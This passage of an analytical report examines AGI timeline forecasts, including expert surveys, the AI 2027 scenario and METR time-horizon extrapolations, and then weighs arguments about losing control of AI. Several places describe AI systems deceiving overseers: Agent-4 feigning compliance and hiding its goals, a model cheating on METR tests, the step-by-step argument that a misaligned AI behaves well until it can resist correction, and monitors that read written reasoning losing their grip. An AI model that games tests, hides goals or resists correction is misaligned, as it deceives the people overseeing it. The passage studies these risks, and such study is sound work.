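Even if the 229 had been a random sample of the world's qualified people, this ranking would be weak. When about half of a random sample of *n* people favour something, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*). That is 6.5 percentage points for 229 people and 7.3 for the 179 who rated the top model. The share of qualified people who favour the top model could then be between 43% and 58%. Models next to each other in the ranking are at most about four points apart, so their order could easily be due to chance.

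The top and bottom models are nine points apart. For two separate samples of this size, the margin of error on the difference would be about ten points. Largely the same people rated both models, so the real margin may be somewhat smaller, and the top model may really be ahead of the bottom one. But the counts don't show which answers came from the same person, so nobody can calculate the real margin from the report.

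The two lowest-ranked models have almost the same number of supporters, but the last column shows that 36% of respondents thought supervised chip centres would be ineffective, against 26% for the two-division agency. Pooling chips in supervised centres divided respondents more than any other idea.

The 229 participants were not a random sample, so the margin of error understates the uncertainty. The Millennium Project posted an open invitation to its *AGI global governance Real-Time Delphi* (2023) on its website, with an access code any reader could use, and also recruited through its own network. The participants included Stuart Russell, but also two science fiction authors, five people from the Spanish consultancy LKS, and Glenn himself. Colleagues tend to think alike, so five of them tell us less than five strangers would. Only 3% of participants came from Africa.

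Self-selection can greatly affect survey results. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and their median answer was 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when the organisers of a Harvard event on the subject asked attendees nearly the same question before it began, the median was about 50%. The wording had changed a little and more than two years had passed, but much of the tenfold difference probably comes from who chose to attend.

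Nobody asked the participants in Phase 2 when AGI would arrive or when people might lose control of it. The report mentions that many experts think AGI could come in three to five years, as Glenn also said in 2024, but this is background, not a survey result. In a comment, one participant put a 90% chance on a "singularity event" within six years. The survey is useful as a list of rules that interested people would like and of objections to those rules, but it provides no estimate of the time available. Its chair later led the UN's expert panel on AGI.

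### Surveys that asked for a date

AI Impacts did ask for dates, in a survey it emailed in October 2023 to researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. The survey reached 18,459 working addresses and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. Choosing people by their publications is much better than an open invitation because enthusiasts cannot volunteer, but the 85% who did not reply may think differently.

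The median date for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform humans at every task, was 2047. This was 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026). The date for "full automation of labor" moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116.

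The 69-year gap between the forecasts for machines outperforming people at every task (2047) and at every job (2116) is hard to justify. Jobs are made of tasks, so machines that can do every task better than people can also do every job better. Sarma and colleagues explain the later date by the time it takes to deploy the technology across the economy. But AI Impacts told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both cases, so most of the gap is probably an effect of the wording. Sarma and colleagues also report that, even with one fixed definition, a change of framing can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. For example, respondents give different forecasts when asked "By what year is there a 50% chance?" and "How likely is it within 20 years?", although the two questions should lead to the same one.

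Analysts also had to derive the 2047 date from the researchers' answers. Each researcher gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the analysts then fitted a continuous curve to each person's answers and combined the curves, and that both steps require judgment calls.

The 2023 survey is now three years old. AI Impacts ran another in 2024. In July 2025 its lead researcher, Katja Grace, wrote in a reply to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025) that the results "should be out soon". In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one.

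The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has more recent figures. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its monthly surveys of 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and technologists. The Institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Because it surveys the same people repeatedly, it can see whether they change their minds and, eventually, whether they were right.

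Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters about AGI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast of 2050 from experts and 2047 from superforecasters. The Institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

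Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Assuming it does, the experts put the chance of its arriving before 2039 at 25%, before 2050 at 50% and before 2065 at 75%. Multiplying these by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so AGI becomes more likely than not in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate, because multiplying the medians of two answers may not give the view of any actual panellist, but "experts expect AGI by 2050" still overstates what they said.

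The panellists were also predicting the panel's opinion, because the Institute asked how likely it was that more than half of them would agree, before 2100, that AGI existed. People can disagree about that long after a system meets the definition. In November 2025, readers criticised the Institute for reporting answers to another question of this kind as if they were plain probabilities, and it corrected its report.

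A third group expects AGI much sooner. AI Digest's open survey for 2025 asked when high-level machine intelligence, defined as AI better than humans at every cognitive task, would arrive. The median answer was 2030, according to *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a joint analysis by Epoch AI, the AI Futures Project and AI Digest, describes the survey as a way to track something like "an 'AI 2027 worldview'". Participants chose to take part, and many probably knew and liked the scenario.

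| Survey | Asked | Who answered | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2023 | Published AI researchers | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | Published AI researchers | Every occupation can be automated | 2116 |
| AI Digest | 2025 | Volunteers | AI outperforms humans at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 2026 | Selected experts | AI outperforms top professionals in non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
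| Forecasting Research Institute | 2026 | Superforecasters | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |

The selected experts think AGI is much further off than the heads of the AI companies do. Hassabis expects it by late 2029, while the panel gives it about a one in five chance by 2039. Hassabis's definition requires the full range of human cognitive abilities, which is at least as demanding as the Institute's test, so the gap reflects a disagreement about how fast AI will improve rather than a difference in definitions.

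### Surveys that asked about catastrophe

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive do not establish when control might be lost. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledged that experts disagreed about how likely loss of control was. In these surveys, the question closest to loss of control is AI Impacts' question about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5%, but the mean among the 1,321 researchers who answered was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. This version of the question set no time limit, so the answers cannot be used to set a deadline. AI Impacts asked other participants about the next 100 years, which is not much help in planning for 2030.

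In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to estimate the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population died within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median estimates for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

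| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the panel's forecasts, faster progress multiplies the risk by five in the later years and by about twelve before 2030. Both optimists and pessimists said this was because speed leaves policy and society less time to adapt. This supports the general case for preparing early, though even in the higher forecasts most of the danger comes after 2030. The forecasts also concern the loss of a tenth of humanity, which is different from losing control of AI.

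The panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The panel gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it happened at all, would come by 2031, which works out at about 16% overall.

Saeri and colleagues got higher estimates from a classic Delphi study, in which 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. A "catastrophic" outcome meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or damage to civilisation on a similar scale. If organisations carried on as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of such an outcome by late 2030. They put the chance at 21.5% (interval 16.9% to 26.4%) for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or the ability to copy themselves.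 Even with practical safeguards, five risks stayed above 10%.

Those figures are difficult to take at face value. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. The risks overlap, so the true total is lower, perhaps much lower, but nobody asked the experts to estimate it. Their 21.5% for one risk is also higher than the Institute's 16% for all AI accidents and attacks together, even though the Institute counts events with as few as 50 deaths. This is partly because Saeri and colleagues report means, which a few very worried people can raise, while the Institute reports medians. Saeri and colleagues also count harms such as the collapse of democracy. They warn that their figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

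Researchers may also have become more supportive of slowing AI development. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked 675 researchers which rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, and 35% chose slower, 27% the current speed and 38% faster. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The percentages are not directly comparable, because the first survey asked about AI progress in general and the second about the most advanced systems.

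### How good have these forecasters been?

Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2050, and Sarma and colleagues point out that too few AGI forecasts have resolved to tell good forecasters from bad ones. For now, short-term predictions are the only way to test forecasters.

On that test, the cautious panel has underestimated the pace of progress. In April 2026, AI systems could complete software tasks that take a skilled person 1.5 hours, with an 80% success rate, on a benchmark run by METR. The Institute's median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. AI had made more than four fifths of the gain expected by December in under three weeks.

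Superforecasters have not clearly done better than experts. In 2022 the Institute brought together 169 people from both groups for a tournament on long-term risks. By mid-2025, 38 of its short-term questions on AI, pandemics, climate change and nuclear war had answers, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall. On AI alone, Todd's comparison found that superforecasters had underestimated progress more than experts had.

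The volunteers were self-selected and so unrepresentative, but they forecast 2025 fairly well. The AI Futures Project found that their combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care about AI. This lends some support to their date of 2030 for AGI, though skill at forecasting one year's test scores may not extend to forecasting AGI.

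All this is a reason to plan for AGI arriving earlier than the panel's date of 2050, but we can't use it to calculate how much earlier. Experts can underestimate how fast AI will improve on benchmarks and still be right about when AGI will arrive, if the abilities that benchmarks don't measure turn out to be the hard ones.

The panel's median expert also gave a 25% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. The first such restriction would probably come decades before AGI if the panel is right about both dates, but could easily come after AGI if Hassabis is right. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not count towards the forecast because Anthropic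 had already released both systems.

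## How do scenarios and trend models arrive at dates?

Unlike an expert answering a survey, someone who writes a scenario has to explain what happens before the date they give. Someone who builds a trend model has to name a quantity, how fast it grows and how much of it would be enough for artificial general intelligence. Readers can therefore see which parts of the date rest on evidence and which the author chose.

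### How scenario analysis works

Scenario analysis works out several possible futures in detail and looks for policies that would help in more than one of them. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, wrote five such futures for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. The usual steps are:

1. Choose the drivers, which are the uncertain factors that matter most. One of the Centre's was whether AI-automated research makes capabilities grow rapidly.
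2. List the forms each driver could take, combine them, and discard the combinations that contradict themselves. Futurists call this morphological analysis.
3. Turn each remaining combination into a story in which every event has a cause.
4. Mark the branch points, where a different decision would send the story somewhere else.
5. Put the same policy into every story and see where it fails.

Suppose the drivers are whether AI automates its own research by 2029 and whether the US and China cooperate, which gives four scenarios. A licensing law that takes from 2027 to 2030 to write and staff would come too late in both scenarios with early automation. An emergency power to stop a training run, which a parliament could pass in six months, would be in force in time in all four. But in the two scenarios without cooperation, a government might not use it for fear that its rival would overtake it.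 The exercise exposes a weakness in each policy, but the 2029 date for automated research was assumed rather than estimated.

A scenario is therefore a forecast only if its author attaches a probability to it. The Centre for Future Generations calls its scenarios "not predictive". Wood (2024), in *Cautionary tales and a ray of hope*, told four stories about the transition to AGI and hoped that all but one would be "self-blocking prophecies", which people prevent because they have read them.

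Adding detail to a scenario makes it more vivid but less likely to come true. If a scenario needs ten things to happen, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰). A government that prepared only for that scenario would probably be preparing for a sequence of events that won't happen.

Avin (2024), who studies global risks, defends scenarios because plain expert prediction has a poor record, which he attributes to biases, partial perspectives, nonlinear trends and hidden feedback. He thinks workshops, scenarios and role-plays are perhaps the most promising tools, provided they are realistic and use data. They probably help most with feedback. A survey respondent can forget that AI may speed up AI research, but someone writing a scenario in which AI automates some research one year has to decide how that affects the next.

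### The Millennium Project's five futures

The Millennium Project planned to end its three-phase study of AGI with scenarios. Heinonen and Pättikangas (2023) said in *Presentation of the Report Phase 1 by the Millennium Project* that the scenarios would be based on expert opinions from Phase 1 and Delphi results from Phase 2. In July 2024 The Millennium Project (2024) announced initial drafts by five authors: Glenn, Goertzel, Wood, the futurist José Cordeiro and Mariana Todorova, Bulgaria's AI representative to UNESCO. The drafts then went to peer review, and The Millennium Project (2026) released the finished report on 15 August 2026. This took two years, which is about the shortest time in which Hassabis now expects AGI to arrive.

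In *Insights on AGI at the XVI HSE International Academic Conference*, Di Berardo (2026) matches each of five scenarios to a form of governance. All five run to 2035.

| Scenario | Governance |
|---|---|
| Humanity Gets Lucky | Countries cooperate early |
| UN AGI Governance | The UN leads a structured system with several levels |
| ASI Awakens | Governance is decentralised |
| Robotto-san Becomes Prime Minister | Institutions evolve and integrate rights |
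| Too Little, Too Late | Institutions fail |

The Project says the scenarios range from failure to success. The outcome depends mostly on whether institutions act together and early enough, and failure does not require anyone to intend harm. The Phase 1 material that Heinonen and Pättikangas presented put AGI ten to twenty years away and warned that a treaty could take longer than that, which is what happens in the scenario "Too Little, Too Late".

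The "Robotto-san" scenario is harder to classify as good or bad. According to Mindplex's *Beneficial AGI Summit 2025* (2025), Cordeiro described a nuclear conflict between the two Koreas being averted in 2032 and a robot becoming prime minister of Japan in 2035. Cordeiro regards AI as a saviour and worries more about human stupidity, but someone who wants people to stay in charge might consider the same scenario a failure.

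The scenarios also reflect who wrote them. Goertzel's company promotes decentralised AI and Glenn has campaigned for a UN agency, and the set includes a scenario for each idea. An idea's success in a scenario is not evidence that it would work. Di Berardo's list also omits a future in which AI progress stalls, which Özcan and colleagues thought worth including. The scenarios don't help to estimate dates, because the Project chose 2035 as the end point before the authors had finished writing.

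Scenarios can help test policies, and the Millennium Project has used them this way before. For an earlier study of work and technology up to 2050, it wrote three scenarios, held 29 national workshops to find responses to them, and had a global panel assess the resulting 90 actions. Its *AGI Impacts on Social Coherence by 2035* proposes similar work on AGI. Until someone does that work, the five futures show which governance choices their authors consider decisive, but not which policies would work in all five.

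### AI 2027: a scenario that was meant to predict

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) aimed for accuracy in *AI 2027*. They wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the months up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They drew on trend extrapolations, wargames, expert feedback and experience of working at OpenAI.

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company. Its Agent-1 is good at coding and takes over much of the engineering, which speeds up the development of Agent-2, a better AI researcher. In The Star's summary, *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), Agent-4 is making a year's worth of research breakthroughs every week by late 2027 and threatens to go rogue. Each new agent is harder to supervise than the last, and Agent-4 only pretends to comply.

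The later dates in the scenario depend heavily on that speed. At a year of research per week, ten years of progress take ten weeks. If automation made research only five times faster, the same progress would take two years, and the events of late 2027 would stretch to the end of the 2020s, giving governments time to notice a problem and pass a law.

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain must finally choose between racing ahead with Agent-4 and slowing down to work with systems it can supervise. The authors wrote the race ending first, then added the slowdown to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. The slowdown is hopeful only by comparison. *AI 2040*, a later AI Futures Project scenario by several of the same authors, says *AI 2027* predicted either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

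The year in the title of *AI 2027* was its authors' modal year for AGI, the single most likely one, though many readers took it as their expected date. Their medians were somewhat later. If someone gives 2027 a 20% chance, the years before it 10% in total, and spreads the other 70% thinly over the following decades, then 2027 is the most likely year, but AGI will still probably come later. The year in the title of *AI 2040* is a policy goal, because in that scenario humanity deliberately delays superintelligence until 2040.

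### How the story compares with 2026

In August 2026 the authors compared the scenario with events. They estimated that actual progress was roughly 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, depending on which measures they counted and how they combined them.

| In the scenario | The authors' verdict in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI automates much coding in early 2026 | Very close |
| China consolidates its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it |
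| The best Chinese models are about six months behind | Basically right; about four months on one index, which may understate the gap |
| The leading company can keep out criminal hackers and rogue insiders | Doubtful; Anthropic and OpenAI are not yet secure against AI agents |
| AI becomes a bigger public issue | No rise in the chosen survey; their largest error |

The scenario's predictions were more accurate about technology than about politics. This matters for governance because the branch between racing and slowing depends on what governments do. The predictions were also less accurate about how much AI speeds up research, which the later dates depend on. The authors now think AI was speeding up research less in early 2025 than they had assumed, so progress started from further back.

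The acceleration Amodei described in September fits the story's mechanism, but current speed-ups are still far below Agent-4's fifty-fold. Kokotajlo's own median estimate in August was that AI made programmers at AI companies about twice as fast.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) calculates that if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, the milestone it calls Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. It defines this milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The definition is useful because it describes a choice a company could face, and so avoids arguments about what counts as intelligence.

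The authors' forecasts have moved both later and earlier. FutureSearch, a forecasting group that had predicted later dates from the start, found that three of the authors moved towards its dates during 2025. In early 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland moved his earlier by a similar amount. The August revision, the latest so far, made the forecasts slightly earlier still. Brendan Halstead, who gave his own forecast for the first time, put the chance of Automated Coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

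Halstead chose those numbers over the 70% and nearly 90% that the group's model gave with his inputs, because he thought the model was overconfident. Lifland had also adjusted the result of the model behind *AI 2027*. It put superhuman coding in December 2028, but he added time for unknown problems and gave 2030, which he now thinks looks more accurate. Even when forecasters use an explicit model, the final date depends partly on personal judgment.

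All these forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The group made this a common rule in August, after finding that its members had been making different assumptions about government intervention. The mid-2028 date therefore applies to a world in which nobody slows AI down.

### What players do at the branch point

In a tabletop exercise, people decide under pressure whether to race or slow down, a choice that a scenario's author makes for the characters. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which players represent governments and AI companies as the technology advances. The paper draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years.

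Races between the teams tended to destabilise the game's world, and cooperation between states was important for avoiding catastrophe. Players reached international agreements, but these were often hard to sustain. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal because it affects whether a team can keep its lead. Unexpected crises could also change the course of a game.

These are facilitators' observations, not the results of a controlled experiment. Players know that nobody will really die, and they may race because racing makes a better game. Because the designers decide how quickly the technology can advance, the exercise is better evidence of how agreements come under strain than of when they will be needed. If it is right about the strain, the slowdown branch in *AI 2027* would require more than one vote at OpenBrain.

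### Extrapolating the length of tasks

Trend models start from measurements. The best known uses METR's time horizon, which rates an AI system by the length of the tasks it can complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, records how long they take, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how a system's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

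An AI system with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours. The system usually finishes much faster, so the horizon is not the length of time it can work alone, although people often describe it that way. Its chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at around a third and had mixed results on the rest.

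If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it has grown from its present length *H₀* to *H₀* × 2^(*t*/*d*). Setting this equal to a target length *H\** and solving for *t* gives

*t* = *d* × log₂(*H\**/*H₀*)

The logarithm counts the doublings still needed, and *d* is how long each one takes.

The newest entry on METR's page, from 8 May 2026, is for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. A month of human work, about 160 hours, is ten times as long as 16 hours, or 3.32 doublings (log₂ 10). At the long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, reaching a one-month horizon would take 23 months. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the recent data, puts growth at tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months, which would shorten the time to 12 months.

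| Target | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| One-month task, 50% success | April 2028 | May 2027 |
| One-month task, 80% success | September 2029 | January 2028 |
| One-year task (2,000 hours), 50% success | About June 2030 | June 2028 |

The middle row starts from METR's 80% horizon for the same model, which is 3.1 hours. Requiring greater reliability makes the projected dates 8 to 17 months later, and an 80% success rate is still poor for important tasks.

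It is unclear which doubling time to use. METR (2026) enlarged its test suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January and found that growth over 2025 was consistent with the historical trend. The tenfold rate is newer, but readers of that analysis noticed that the 50% and 80% horizons, which used to rise together, had diverged. Some suspected measurement noise.

The starting point is uncertain too. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for the Mythos figure. The interval is wide because only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. Its ends are 2.7 doublings apart, so at seven months per doubling, measurement error alone can move the date by 19 months.

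More data may not soon show which trend is right. By December 2026 the slow trend predicts a horizon of about 32 hours and the fast one about 62, but METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *How to game the METR plot* had already pointed out that the original suite had just 14 tasks in the range of one to four hours, where AI progress in 2025 fell. In a note published by METR (2026), one of the method's main authors still stands by the core results but says many people overstate their precision.

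The tasks are also tidier than most work. They have clear instructions and success criteria a computer can check, and the AI agents are compared with people new to the project. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks. In other fields it found similar exponential growth but very different time horizons, so a date forecast for month-long software projects can't be applied to month-long diplomacy.

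### When AI speeds up its own development

The formula assumes that every doubling takes equally long, but recursive self-improvement could make each one quicker than the last. Suppose each takes a fraction *r* of the time of the one before. Then *n* doublings take

*t* = *d* × (1 − *rⁿ*) / (1 − *r*)

For the one-year task, *n* is about 7. Starting from a seven-month doubling, the date changes as follows.

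| Each doubling takes | Months needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 20% less time than the last | 28 | August 2028 |
| 10% less | 36 | May 2029 |
| The same time | 49 | About June 2030 |
| 10% more | 66 | November 2031 |

With *r* at 0.9, the total can never exceed 70 months, so the model predicts infinitely long tasks by March 2032. That result is absurd, which is a reason not to trust the formula far ahead. The last row covers the opposite case, in which research gets harder faster than AI speeds it up.

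METR found that a steady exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. That is decent evidence about the past, but most of the AI systems in the data were too weak to help much with research, so the data provide little evidence about a period in which AI does much of the research itself.

A further problem with *H\** is that Kokotajlo and his *AI 2027* colleagues do not know what time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or even whether any finite one would. Their August model therefore gives most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's inputs were a current uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1. In the same formula, these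 give 5 × log₂(19/1), or 21 months from August 2026, which is May 2028.

This approach makes the target easier to defend but the starting point harder. Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at 4 in an April survey, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. A METR study found an uplift as low as 1.04, which would push the date back to spring 2030. METR thinks its figure was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Employees of an AI company may well overestimate their uplift.

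Kokotajlo was struck that extrapolations of time horizons, uplift and AI company revenue all gave him nearly the same date, and he became somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three separate teams, because he chose the inputs for all three. The authors say they tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, but admit they may still have been biased.

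### The missing link to loss of control

Even a perfect forecast of an AI system's time horizon would not show whether people could control the system. Using the formula to estimate when control would be lost requires a value of *H\** at which control fails, and no experiment has found one. There may be no single value, because control depends on a system's tendencies and access as well as its ability.

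In June 2026 METR could not produce a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on the tests. The cheating may be more informative than the missing figure to anyone worried about control, but the formula does not account for it.

*AI 2027* connects ability to loss of control through its plot, by assuming that Agent-4 has the wrong goals and hides them from its overseers. It gives reasons for this assumption, and experiments have found milder versions of both behaviours. But the milestones in its forecasting model are all levels of ability, so the model's date for superintelligence is a date for loss of control only if one also accepts the assumption about Agent-4.

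Researchers could test this link by giving AI agents of increasing ability the chance to get past realistic monitoring and recording how often they succeed. The results would form a safety curve. If agents with a 16-hour horizon got past the monitoring in 1% of attempts and agents with a 160-hour horizon did so in 30%, a government could choose the risk it would accept and read the corresponding value of *H\** off the curve.

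Overseers can monitor some AI systems by reading the reasoning the systems write down as they work, so a system that can do harder tasks without writing anything down is harder to monitor. Using data up to April 2026, researchers had predicted that the time horizon without written reasoning could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts OpenAI's September model at probably 15 to 40 minutes, so AI reached roughly the level predicted for the end of the decade within months. Nobody has yet shown how long this time horizon can get before monitoring becomes inadequate.

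## Is there a point of no return, and is it near?

Rules for AI have a strict deadline only if people could permanently lose control of it. Some researchers expect that to happen suddenly, when people can no longer correct a capable system. Others expect people to lose influence gradually as institutions grow dependent on AI. Still others think organisations change slowly enough that society will usually have time to adapt.

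The incidents of 2026 have made the argument less abstract, but it is easy to read too much into them. An AI system can misbehave without being able to stop people from correcting it, and even if it evades correction for a while, the damage may be repairable. A sudden and permanent loss of control would require misbehaviour, successful resistance to correction and irreversible results. A gradual loss could happen even if every AI system involved did exactly what its owner asked, so it would require only the irreversible results.

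### Abrupt loss

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, lists the main accounts in which AI systems seize control quickly. They run from Eliezer Yudkowsky's in 2008 and Nick Bostrom's in 2014 to *AI 2027*. The usual argument goes like this:

1. Developers train an AI system that ends up with a goal they did not intend.
2. Correction or shutdown would keep it from reaching almost any such goal, so it has a reason to avoid both.
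3. While it is too weak to win, open resistance would only get it corrected, so it behaves well.
4. It resists once it is likely to succeed, and people then have little time to respond.

If this is right, good behaviour is poor evidence of safety, because a system that would resist control later behaves just as well now as a safe one. A government that waited for an unmistakable warning might get it only when control was lost.

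The argument is weakest at the third step, which requires the system, and every weaker system before it, to judge its own strength correctly and hide its goal through every test. Some of the weaker systems would presumably act too early and get caught. That would warn people, although fixing the behaviour they caught might leave better-hidden behaviour in place.

Researchers can look for the abilities an AI system would need to resist human control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* suggests tracking whether systems can copy themselves without help, resist shutdown and improve the software that surrounds them. It also points out that people could lose control by deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems, which would require no deception.

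### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control permanently without a sudden jump in AI ability or any coordinated betrayal. In its account, economies and states serve people fairly well today not only because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because institutions need their work. In the US, pay for labour has made up around 60% of GDP for over a century. A government that needs skilled taxpayers has a reason to educate people, and one that needs soldiers has to consider that they might refuse orders.

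AI could end that dependence. Companies and states that hand more work and decisions to AI would outcompete those that hold back. A state that lived off taxes on AI profits might come to resemble today's oil states, which rely little on taxing their citizens and have less reason to listen to them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if people noticed they were losing power and used the state to protect themselves, they would move the problem to the state rather than solve it. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everybody an income, people come to depend on the government just as it stops depending on them. Meanwhile, the companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy. People might also get richer throughout, which would make their loss of power harder to see.

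Suppose a state raises 50% of its revenue from taxes on work, and this share falls by four percentage points a year. A general strike would threaten half the state's revenue at the start, 30% after five years and 10% after ten. Citizens would lose their hold over the state gradually, so rules meant to preserve that hold would have no single deadline. A law that kept people in the army or the courts would help less the later it came.

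Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. In them, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas he argues that, judging by history, conflict and organised action would probably change its course. He thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause a social upheaval before the technology arrives. This is a good argument against a smooth slide but a weaker one against the catastrophe itself, because people can resist and lose. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people would have less and less power to resist. They survey ways to slow the process but admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

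### AI as a normal technology

In April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a third view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor. They reject treating AI as something like a separate species, and they expect it to spread slowly in fields where mistakes are dangerous.

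Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restated the view in November. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. They would like to speed up the trials as well.

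If they are right, people would usually have time to notice a failure and repair it. They do not say that society is ready to do so. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central, with AI alignment as only one part of a broad set of protections. They also complain that some of the AI industry's strongest critics share its belief that technology alone decides the outcome, and so concentrate on slowing the technology down.

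The view is weakest where AI can do harm without being widely adopted first. A hospital may need ten years to adopt an AI system that could attack its network today. AI companies also face fewer delays when they use AI in their own research, so self-improvement could advance inside a few firms while everyone else is still adapting.

Kapoor and colleagues tested that possibility. In their first trials, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that frontier AI agents had produced. They see this as part of a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Five days earlier, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had said it thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The two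 findings are compatible because a model can cross such a threshold well before it can do open-ended research unaided.

The three positions would have a government prepare for different things.

| | Abrupt loss | Gradual disempowerment | Normal technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why people could not recover | AI systems defeat attempts to correct them | People no longer have the power to insist | Usually they could |
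| What a rule has to beat | The first system able to resist | The slow loss of that power | The spread of each risky use |
| What would count against it | People keep catching early attempts, and the fixes last | People take back work or powers they had given to AI | AI transforms safety-critical work as fast as its abilities grow |

### The attack on Hugging Face

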